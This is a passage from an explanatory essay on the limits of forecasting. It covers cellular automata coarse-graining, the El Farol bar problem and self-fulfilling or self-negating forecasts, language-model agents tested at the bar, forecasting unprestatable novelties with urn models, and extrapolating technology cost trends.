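Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were Rule 30, three other rules, and the mirror images and colour reversals of these four. The search may have failed for them only because the computers of the time could not handle larger blocks. Rule 110 has a simple coarse version, but it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. A summary that records only whether each block reads 01010 therefore records "no" for every block after that row.

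Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for less trivial cases. One was an automaton with 14 colours that can also carry out any computation. Its coarse version has four colours and never changes, so it correctly forecasts that certain large structures will stay where they are. But the automaton's designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their colour, which probably made lasting structures more likely.

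Rule 184 is a more practical example, although it is not thought to be irreducible. Black cells represent cars on a one-lane road, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Summarising pairs of cells as empty, half full or full gives a three-colour rule that tracks jams without tracking every car.

Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, used the work of Israeli and Goldenfeld to argue that irreducibility should not hamper any natural or social science with an empirical basis, because scientists nearly always ask coarse-grained questions. Wolfram partly agrees. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", though he thinks that neither AI nor anything else can provide a shortcut for the rest. But even if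 some summary of a system is predictable, the one people care about may not be. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the system determines which summaries work, so a forecaster can choose only among those.

### Are living and social systems harder?

Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues argue in *More complex complexity* that coarse-graining loses more information in living systems than in physical ones, and more still in human societies. Gas molecules follow fixed rules and have a fixed set of possible states. Nobody can trace them all, and *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows that exact prediction is hard even for simple models in which particles move and collide on a grid. Yet the gas's pressure and temperature follow a short formula. Beckage and colleagues call this first-order irreducibility.

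Living systems have second-order irreducibility, in their terms, because the rules and the possible states change as the system evolves. For example, feathers may first have kept dinosaurs warm and later helped them fly, which opened up new ways of life for birds and for the species around them. Individuals also differ, as if each cell of an automaton had its own rule. Human societies have third-order irreducibility because people also imagine new possibilities and act on them, as the inventors of the internet did.

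The ranking is plausible, but Beckage and colleagues do not measure the information lost in any of the three cases. They also combine the problem of how much computation a simulation needs with the separate problem of whether the forecaster can know its rules. Differences between individuals make a simulation larger, but the forecaster can still run it if the rules are known. The same is true of rules that change according to a fixed higher rule. If nobody can know the new rules in advance, as Beckage and colleagues believe of evolution and invention, the forecaster cannot build the simulation, even with unlimited computing power.

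### From automata to societies

Irreducibility would limit a forecast about a society only under conditions that are hard to meet. The forecaster would need a nearly complete model and nearly complete data, because otherwise the forecast would fail from ignorance before irreducibility mattered. The hard computation would also have to arise from the society's actual state, whereas Cook had to design special starting rows for Rule 110.

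Irreducibility fixes only the approximate number of steps a prediction needs. A computer may take those steps much faster than the system does, even though Beckage and colleagues describe an irreducible system as one that has to unfold on its own time scale. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful because the computer finishes long before the weather arrives.

Finally, the question would have to depend on fine detail. Gershenson estimates that nobody can predict the position of a single vehicle much more than two minutes ahead, yet a traffic engineer can expect a queue at the same bridge every Friday. The test that Israeli and Goldenfeld used on automata suggests when a summary that leaves out such detail will fail. Suppose two countries have the same unemployment rate and the same average debt, but in one of them a few banks hold most of the risky loans. If a fall in house prices ruins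 one economy and not the other, those two figures were not enough, and the forecaster has to add the concentration of loans. But a social forecast does not have to pass the test exactly. AI weather models leave out small eddies and still predict large-scale weather well for days.

Statistical forecasts can work even where no coarse rule is known. Of the first million cells in the centre column of Rule 30, 500,768 are black. A forecaster who gave each cell a 50% chance of being black would do no better than chance on individual cells, but a forecast that half of the million would be black would have been off by less than 0.1 percentage points.

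Totals are this predictable only if the individual outcomes are nearly independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 scattered houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, can expect about 100 fires a year, and the actual number will usually be within 20 of that. But people copy their neighbours and sell shares because others are selling, so their actions are often more like fires in houses in the same dry forest. If each year brings a 1% chance of a blaze that destroys all 10,000 houses, the average is still 100 houses a year, but the number in any given year is either 0 or 10,000.

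## The El Farol bar: forecasts that change what they predict

People's actions can become linked even when nobody copies anyone else, because many people may act on the same forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system whose fastest route away from a concert jams because too many drivers take it. This forecast is self-negating, meaning that people's response to it makes it false. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, if the response makes it true. Both are cases of reflexivity, the effect of beliefs and forecasts about a system on the system itself. The best-known model of reflexivity is the El Farol bar problem.

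### A hundred people and one bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide every Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to come, and otherwise stays home.

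No forecast that everybody shares can be right. If everyone expects 40 people, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 80, nobody goes. Thinking harder does not help, because the best choice depends on how the others forecast, and the same attendance record supports many reasonable forecasting methods.

Arthur, an economist, therefore gave each person a private set of simple forecasting rules, which he called predictors. Suppose that attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Four of Arthur's predictors then give these forecasts for the coming Thursday:

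| Predictor | Forecast | Decision |
|:--|:--:|:--:|
| Same as one week earlier | 35 | go |
| Mirror image of last week's figure around 50 | 65 | stay at home |
| Same as two weeks earlier | 22 | go |
| Same as five weeks earlier | 76 | stay at home |

Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, made many copies of them and dealt each person a random handful, for instance 6 or 12. Every week each person acts on whichever of his or her own predictors has lately been the most accurate. Everyone then learns the new attendance figure and updates the record of each predictor. According to Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, the update is

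new error record = λ × old error record + (1 − λ) × |forecast − attendance|,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the faster people forget old mistakes. Chance plays no part once Arthur has dealt the predictors and chosen the starting figures.

### Why the average settles and the weekly figure does not

In Arthur's simulations, average attendance always converged to 60, while weekly attendance kept fluctuating widely. On average, 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. These proportions held even as people kept changing predictors, which Arthur compared to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees die and grow.

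Suppose for a while 70 people use predictors that forecast a crowd, so only the other 30 go to the bar. Predictors that forecast about 30 now look accurate, so people switch to them, and attendance rises again. The reverse happens when too many people expect a quiet night. Arthur admitted that it would be hard to make this argument mathematically exact. The argument fails if the predictors are too alike. For example, if every predictor always forecast fewer than 60 people, all 100 would go every week.

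The same process removes cycles. If the bar filled up every third week, predictors that repeat the figure from three weeks earlier would become the most accurate. People who used them would stay home the next time the bar was due to fill up, and the cycle would disappear.

Zambrano ran Arthur's program for 10,000 weeks. The mean attendance was 59.07, the median was exactly 60 and the standard deviation was 12.8. Although the sequence looked random, attendance moved from one side of the median to the other 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 times for figures in random order, so a quiet week usually followed a crowded one. An outsider who predicted every week that attendance would switch sides of 60 would have been right about 79% of the time. The rule would have failed if all 100 people had used it, because they would all have gone after every crowded week and filled the bar.

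Zambrano explained the average with game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Zambrano's version of the bar has no equilibrium in which everybody makes a definite forecast, but it does have equilibria in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. In all of these, the median attendance is 60 and the mean is within one of it. Zambrano argued mathematically that attendance in Arthur's model resembles such an equilibrium in the long run, although the people in it never choose at random and have not learned to predict one another.

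This explains the average better than the size of the swings. If 100 people each went with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the standard deviation would be √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. In Zambrano's run it was more than twice that, so people must have tended to move together. A weak tendency is enough. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's decisions, then

variance = 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 + 99ρ),

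and a ρ of only 0.06 raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to 12.8.

Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, find the average attendance of 60 trivial. Of the 101 possible forecasts, from 0 to 100, 60 are below 60, so people who forecast at random would go 59% of the time without learning anything. They also criticise Arthur's people for judging predictors by their accuracy rather than by the decisions they lead to. If 59 people come, a forecast of 61 was nearly perfect but led to the wrong decision, while a forecast of 5 was far off but led to the right one.

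Challet and colleagues were interested in whether learning makes the swings smaller. They studied this with the minority game, a simplified relative of the bar problem in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In their version of the bar, people who remembered only the last few weeks wasted more of its capacity than people who decided at random. In an idealised version with many people and short memories, the attendance record contained no clue about whether the next week would be crowded, because people had already acted on every clue, yet the swings were large.

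### Better predictors and a stable forecast

Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if cleverer predictors changed his results in any important way. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, tested this by letting the predictors evolve. Each person had ten formulas, which forecast attendance from a weighted sum of attendance in up to ten past weeks. Ten times before each Thursday, the computer made a slightly altered copy of each formula, tested all 20 on the past 12 weeks and kept the ten best. Each person then acted on their best formula.

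Fogel and colleagues ran this simulation 300 times, for 982 weeks each. After the first 100 weeks, attendance averaged 56.3. Better learning had made the swings larger, with a standard deviation of 17.6 in a typical run. No run settled around 60, and they found no cycles or trends in the weekly figures.

The lower average may come from biased forecasts. Challet and colleagues point out that the weights in such a formula should add up to 1, because otherwise it can forecast too many people week after week, and too many regulars then stay at home. But this bias would not by itself explain why attendance was so erratic.

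Fogel and colleagues could nevertheless forecast how often each level of attendance would occur in the long run. They calculated these frequencies from counts of how often one attendance figure followed another, and the result closely matched 300 new runs. The owner could have used the frequencies to decide how many chairs to buy, but not to predict attendance on a given Thursday. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, cite a proof that when people learn quickly and do not communicate, attendance can be chaotic while its average stays at the equilibrium.

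Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, argues that forecasts of the bar's attendance don't have to fail. In Böhm's view, people go wrong by searching the attendance record for patterns, since this week's attendance depends on this week's forecasts and not on last week's crowd. Böhm proposes that they use a constant forecast instead. Suppose a bar with exactly 60 people is just as pleasant as an evening at home. If everybody always expects 60, nobody has a reason to prefer either option, so any number of people, including 60, may turn up without anyone having chosen badly. Böhm proves that constant forecasts with an error of at most one person in 100 can be stable in this sense.

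But everybody is indifferent, so the forecast does not determine which 60 people go, and Böhm leaves that problem unsolved. A rota would solve it, but the owner could then predict attendance from it. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets concludes that attendance can settle down only if people keep behaving differently from one another. In Böhm's analysis, a forecast that nobody will come is also self-fulfilling if people dislike sitting in the bar alone.

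### Forecasts that everyone can read

The forecasts in Arthur's model are private, but governments, banks and newspapers publish theirs, and people can react to them. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. If a government forecasts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may plant more and prevent it. The government could allow for their reaction and forecast a smaller shortage, but farmers would then react to the new figure, and the corrections seem to have no end.

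In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that there can be a forecast that needs no further correction, because it comes true once people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Simon was writing about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Let f(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate receives if the forecast is p. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so if f has no sudden jumps, the result must equal the forecast at some value of p from 0% to 100%.

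Suppose that El Farol's owner publishes a forecast p every week, and that attendance is 120 − p for any p from 20 to 100. A forecast of 60 is self-consistent because 60 people then come, but the owner may have trouble finding it. If the owner always uses last week's attendance as the new forecast, a first forecast of 70 brings 50 people, the next forecast of 50 brings 70, and the forecasts alternate between 70 and 50 for ever. Moving the forecast only halfway towards the last attendance works much better here, since the forecast after 70 is then 60.

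How well a correction works depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If attendance is 180 − 2p when the forecast is p, only a forecast of 60 comes true. A forecast of 61 leads to an attendance of 58. A forecaster who then uses each attendance as the next forecast will predict 58, 64 and 52, moving further from 60 each time. One who moves only halfway towards the latest attendance will predict 59.5 and then 60.25, getting closer to 60. A self-consistent forecast may therefore exist without a particular forecaster ever reaching it.

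The proof also requires that attendance not jump suddenly as the forecast changes. If all 100 people go when the forecast is below 60 and stay home otherwise, any forecast below 60 fills the bar and any other forecast empties it, so no forecast can be correct.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The owner can avoid this problem by choosing between two forecasts at random. Suppose the owner publishes 59 in 59.4% of weeks and 60 in the rest, so the average forecast is 59.4. All 100 people come when the forecast is 59 and nobody comes when it is 60, so the average attendance is also 59.4. The forecasts are right on average, even though the bar is either packed or empty every week.

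Perdomo proves a much more general result, that calibrated forecasts always exist if the forecaster may choose among forecasts at random, even where people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The forecaster can find calibrated forecasts without knowing how people react, by publishing forecasts, observing the outcomes and adjusting. After n observations, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks about as fast as it would if the forecasts had no effect. The 1954 proofs established that such forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. Perdomo's result assumes that people react to a given forecast in the same way each time, which is doubtful if they learn.

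Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts may not be very useful. In his example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score is about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasting 0% would have improved the score to 0.01, because the event would then have happened 1% of the time. Forecasting 100% would have given the same score, because the event would have happened 99% of the time.

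Research on this subject, called performative prediction, uses two standards for a good forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a forecasting model as stable if no other model would better fit the data it has produced. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. In Perdomo's example, forecasts around 50% are stable but get the worst possible score, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal.

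We cannot choose between those two forecasts by their accuracy, even if the event is a bank collapse. Accuracy can also be the wrong aim. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

### Moore's law and other self-fulfilling forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a milder case. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank may charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay.

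Moore's law probably helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Chip makers came to use the forecast as a timetable, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the advances each new generation of chips would need. A firm that expected its rivals to keep to the timetable had to keep up or lose customers. Suppliers could invest in new machines years in advance because they expected chip makers to be ready to use them.

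It is hard to say how much of the industry's progress Moore's forecast caused, because nobody can rerun history without it. A shared target can coordinate investment but cannot overcome a physical obstacle. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose for decades but levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, even though manufacturers had planned for much higher speeds. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may also attract and coordinate investment.

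### How conditional forecasts avoid the trap

Forecasters can often keep a forecast from negating itself by forecasting what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. There will be many infections unless officials order social distancing, which they do if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%.

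No single probability of many infections can be right, because officials act on the forecast. A forecast of 90% leads them to order distancing, which keeps infections low, while a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and many infections. The forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it. If officials then order distancing, few people fall ill, as predicted, so their response doesn't make the forecast wrong.

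This works because the forecast influences infections only through the officials' decision, which the forecast already includes as a condition. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without an order, its statement about what happens without distancing may turn out false. The forecaster would then have to include voluntary caution among the conditions too. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome, and in a real society there are many. Covid-19 forecasters sometimes simply forecast only a short way ahead, before new policies could make much difference.

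Boeken and colleagues show that the usual scoring rules may reward a dishonest forecaster, because nobody can check the forecast for an action that is not taken. Suppose the true chance of many infections is 99% without distancing and 50% with it. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the officials order distancing, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A dishonest forecaster could claim that distancing would raise the chance to 100%. The officials would then do nothing, and the 99% forecast would have an expected score of about 0.01. One remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

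Even an honest forecaster has to know what each action would do, and past data can mislead them about this. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for comparing policies using statistical models fitted to data collected under earlier policies. When a policy changes, people change their expectations and behaviour, so the relationships in the old data may no longer hold. For example, a shop may find that its rare surprise sales double the day's takings. If it then announces a sale on the first of every month, customers will wait for that day, and the month's takings may hardly rise.

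The standard example in economics is inflation. When prices rise unexpectedly, firms may hire more workers because wages have not caught up. If a government tries to keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high, workers come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. More data from the years before the policy would not reveal this. Lucas's followers therefore tried to model people's aims and expectations directly, hoping these would change less than the statistical relationships. The accuracy of their conditional forecasts depends on those assumptions about people.

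### Language models at the bar

Takata and colleagues recently put AI agents in the position of Arthur's 100 people. They placed 20 agents on a grid with a bar in the middle, and the bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The agents all ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and could move about, keep short notes and talk to others nearby. Their instructions did not mention the limit of 12 or tell them to go to the bar, but most of them went.

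In all ten runs, attendance rose and then levelled off slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were 77% of the time when it was uncrowded and 42% of the time when it was crowded. They also tended to gather in groups before entering, but not when Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, so they were probably drawing on what the model had learned about bars. The problem was easier than Arthur's because agents who found the bar crowded could leave, so they hardly needed a forecast. Takata and colleagues did not compare the agents with ones that decided at random, so it is unclear how well the agents did.

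*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) made that comparison. It reports 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with groups of three or four agents that could not communicate. In each round, the agents saw the attendance in recent rounds and decided whether to go. The baseline was a group of agents that each go at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the group size. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent flips a coin. Three or four agents go in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, so attendance exceeds capacity 31.25% of the time.

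The language models did worse than the coin. Groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the bar in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. All six models were more than a year old by December 2026, and the two GPT models were more than two years old, so current models may behave differently.

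The difference between larger and smaller models is weak evidence about the effect of size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how they added randomness, and they report no margins of error. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. They put 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the groups of four into a category whose members were, on average, part of an overload in only 21% of rounds. But if a bar for two is overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, at least three of the four agents are there each time, so agents in those groups should be part of an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

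The instructions made a large difference. In groups of three larger models with room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for agents told to do the opposite of most people, 81% for those told that patterns repeat and 89% for optimists. The random baseline was 25.9%. Comparing the agents with this baseline is a little unfair, because they earned points for making the right choice, not for preventing overloads. Three agents choosing at random would earn the most points in total by each going half the time, which would overload the bar in 50% of rounds.

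Mori and Johnson suspect that similar models reason alike and so all go at once. Their data give this only limited support. In the groups of three, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and the main problem seems to have been that most agents went too often. Four agents who each independently went 75% of the time would overload a bar for two in 74% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that in shared infrastructure, such as a power grid, a language model could set the probability of using the resource and leave each decision to a random number. With four users and room for two, that would cause an overload almost one time in three, whereas a booking system could prevent overloads entirely.

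## New technologies: forecasting what nobody has yet conceived

El Farol's owner cannot predict attendance on a given Thursday, but knows it will be a whole number from 0 to 100. Technology forecasters may not even know what the possible outcomes are. Nobody in 1950 could have estimated the probability that people would buy books through a web browser, because the question would have made no sense. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that no amount of data or computing power can remove this kind of ignorance.

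### Possibilities that nobody can list

To make predictions, physicists first choose the quantities that describe a system, such as the position and momentum of each planet. All possible combinations of these quantities' values form the phase space, and the laws of motion determine the system's path through it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) claim in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that biologists cannot do the same for evolution, because evolution keeps adding quantities that matter.

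Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover in the water without rising or sinking. Some early fish had lungs, which happened to affect how well they floated. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac holding both air and water could then evolve into a swim bladder. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The general argument has four steps:

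1. Every part of an organism has many effects, most of which make no difference to its survival at the time.
2. New surroundings can make one of these effects useful. The surroundings include other evolving species, so nobody can list all the uses a part might one day have.
3. Each new use opens up others that were not available before, as the swim bladder did for the worm.
4. The set of possible outcomes therefore changes along the way, and nobody can write down a probability distribution without knowing what the outcomes are.

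Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of new things one step away from what exists now. For fish with lungs, it included the swim bladder but not the worm that lives in swim bladders. An outcome is unprestatable if nobody can list it in advance, which means nobody can give it a probability either.

Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, including Longo and the management scholar Teppo Felin, apply the argument to the economy in *Economics for a creative world* (2014). Mainframe computers and the chip made the personal computer possible. Its wide sale made word processing possible, and later innovations led to the web and to selling on the web. They describe each innovation as enabling the next without causing it. Old objects also gain new uses. A screwdriver can serve as the aerial of a short-wave radio, but nobody could have listed that use in 1850. *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux,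 Koppl and Kauffman, 2024) has since developed a framework for economic theory that accepts such limits on what anyone can list.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is not a proof. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name every new use that might evolve for parts of the human body in the next three million years, because nobody could name all the future environments or know when the list was complete. But a computer could in principle print every possible text of 1,000 characters, and these would include short descriptions of a great many future inventions. Nobody could pick those texts out from the rest or give them sensible probabilities, so a list of future inventions may exist and still be useless to a forecaster.

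Longo and colleagues give a related example from chemistry. About 10^260 different proteins 200 amino acids long are possible, and a chemist can describe them all in one line. Yet the universe could not make them all even in 10^39 times its present age. Most will never exist, and the chemist cannot tell from the description which ones will.

### How this differs from chaos and irreducibility

Chaos and computational irreducibility both leave the set of possible states fixed. A weather forecaster cannot predict the temperature three weeks ahead, but past records for the same date provide a reasonable probability distribution. Nobody knows a shortcut for computing Rule 30, but every cell will be black or white. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes the same point with a coin, which we know will land on heads or tails. Better measurements help against chaos and a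 faster computer helps against irreducibility, but neither would have helped a forecaster in 1850 foresee radio aerials.

Physicists also study systems that gain new parts, such as an open container that gas can flow into. Longo and colleagues argue that this causes no great difficulty, because physicists know the properties of any molecule that might enter and the probability that the number of molecules will grow. They believe a new organ or product is different, since it may have properties that nobody had thought to measure.

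### Probabilities for "something new"

In a comment also called *Economics for a creative world*, Pelikan (2014) criticised Koppl and colleagues for "illegitimate extensions of initially sound arguments". According to their reply, he thought they had neglected causes that make an outcome more probable but not certain. They answered that such probabilities again require a list of possible outcomes, unless the outcomes are described "only in very general terms".

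Many forecasts can cover things nobody has yet conceived, because they predict a category without specifying its members. A biologist can predict that insects will become resistant to a new pesticide without knowing which mutation will protect them. An engineer can estimate the chance that somebody will sell a battery at half today's price by 2040, including one of a design nobody has conceived. Such forecasts fail only when the novelty doesn't fit any category the forecaster thought of.

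A forecaster can also reserve some probability for "none of the above". The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for this in 1838, which Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains and defends. Suppose that a naturalist already knows of t kinds of bird and then records N birds in a new forest. De Morgan's rule is

chance that the next bird is of a new kind = 1 ÷ (N + t + 1).

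With four known kinds and 15 recorded birds, the chance that the next bird is a new kind is 1 in 20, or 5%. The chance that it is a known kind recorded six times is (6 + 1) ÷ 20, or 35%. The rule's weakness is that it gives the same 5% chance of a new kind whether the 15 birds included ten new kinds or none.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines a more flexible rule:

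chance of something new = (α × D + θ) ÷ (N + θ),

where N is the number of observations and D is the number of them that were new at the time. The number θ reflects how much novelty the forecaster expected at the start, and α, which must be below 1, sets how strongly past novelty raises the forecast. With α at 0.5 and θ at 1, a forecaster who has seen four new things in 20 observations puts the chance of another at 3 ÷ 21, or 14%. If 16 of the 20 were new, the chance is 9 ÷ 21, or 43%. Statisticians have also studied how to estimate this chance from the data. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet call it the missing mass. A standard estimate is the share of observations that are still the only one of their kind, so three such birds out of 20 would suggest a chance of 15%.

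Schipper has technology and even threats to civilisation in mind, and imagines a funding agency that wonders whether its next project will produce something truly new. The rule treats the order of past observations as irrelevant, which is reasonable if the agency chooses and runs its projects the same way every year. It would mislead the agency if a new instrument suddenly doubled the pace of discovery. It also does not indicate whether the new thing will be a vaccine or a weapon, which is mainly what someone worried about threats to civilisation wants to know.

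### An urn that gains new colours

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) turned the adjacent possible into a model that makes testable predictions. An urn holds balls of different colours, which stand for ideas, songs or inventions. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with ρ more balls of the same colour, so popular things become more popular. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn, which stand for the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

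Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, ρ is 2 and ν is 1. Three draws might go like this:

| Draw | Colour drawn | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next colour is new |
|:--:|:--|:--|:--:|
| 1 | red (new) | 3 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 in 6 |
| 2 | red | 5 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 in 8 |
| 3 | green (new) | 5 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 white, 1 black | 4 in 12 |

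The first ball drawn is red, so two extra red balls go into the urn, together with a green and a yellow one. The second ball is also red, but because red is no longer new, only red balls are added. Drawing a green ball then adds white and black ones, which were not in the urn at the start.

If D is the number of different colours seen in N draws, the chance that the next colour is new is (2 + D) ÷ (2 + 2N + 2D). Once N is much larger than D, this is close to D ÷ 2N, so D grows roughly as the square root of N. Four times as many draws yield about twice as many colours. In general, D grows as N^(ν/ρ) when ν is smaller than ρ. When ν is larger than ρ, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate.

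Schipper's rule with α at 0.5 has the same long-run growth. A forecaster can therefore assign a probability to "something new" even when the possibilities are expanding, as long as they do not have to say what it will be. The growth depends on novelties making other novelties possible. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that in an older urn model without this effect, the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws. De Morgan's rule produces the same slow growth. Starting with no known kinds, it gives an average of about 5 kinds after 100 observations and 10 after 10,000, whereas square-root growth would multiply the number by ten between those two points.

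Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of words in texts, songs played on the music site Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags people attach to things online. In all four, the number of different items grew in proportion to the total number of items raised to a power below 1, a pattern called Heaps' law. The frequency of the rarer items also roughly followed a power of their rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. In the example above, the model predicts that the 20th most common colour will turn up about a quarter as often as the 10th. Related items also came in clusters; songs by the same artist, for instance, were closer together than they would be in a random order. The simple urn does not produce such clusters, so Tria and colleagues added a version in which each draw makes related colours more likely to come next.

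These data are a weak test of Kauffman's claim. A song counted as a novelty when a particular listener first played it, even if it had been in the catalogue for years, and anyone could have listed everything in the catalogue. Heaps' law can also arise when people draw from a large, fixed collection in which some items are much more popular than others. The clusters are better evidence than Heaps' law that one novelty leads to another. But Tria and colleagues acknowledge that they could observe only what people did, not the possibilities open to them.

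### Extending a cost trend

The price of a technology can often be forecast better than its design. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar modules to milk and beer. Their model is a random walk with a trend, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. For every possible past year, they calculated the average change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

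For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past changes, the average squared error should be roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the only term that more historical data can reduce. If the estimated trend is wrong by one percentage point a year, the forecast is off by about ten points after ten years. With m at 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one year.

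The actual errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as in the simplest version of the model, apparently because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model gave a realistic range of errors for all the technologies together. Some technologies had changed course abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make the ranges useless.

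They then forecast the price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, and their formula puts the 95% range at roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is too wide for a factory's budget, but an energy planner in 2013 could have concluded from the forecast that much cheaper solar power was likely.

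The test probably makes such forecasts look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which those would be. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose while experts in the United States spent decades publishing estimates that were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond also chose technologies largely because data were available, and inventions that failed early may leave no long price records.

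Knowing more about production may not improve the forecasts much. Under Wright's law, costs fall as the total number of units ever made rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on a trend over time, and found that their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

Forecasters can extrapolate the cost of solar modules because dollars per watt means the same thing whatever is inside the module. Many separate improvements contribute to the trend, and forecasters don't need to identify any of them. Some trends may also persist because firms aim for them, as chip makers did with Moore's law. For a breakthrough, there is no past data to extrapolate. Nobody could have fitted a cost curve to solar modules before the first one had a price, and the curve doesn't show what people will do with cheap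 modules. Similarly, forecasters can't infer what AI systems will be able to do from the trend in computing costs alone.

### The record of long-range forecasts

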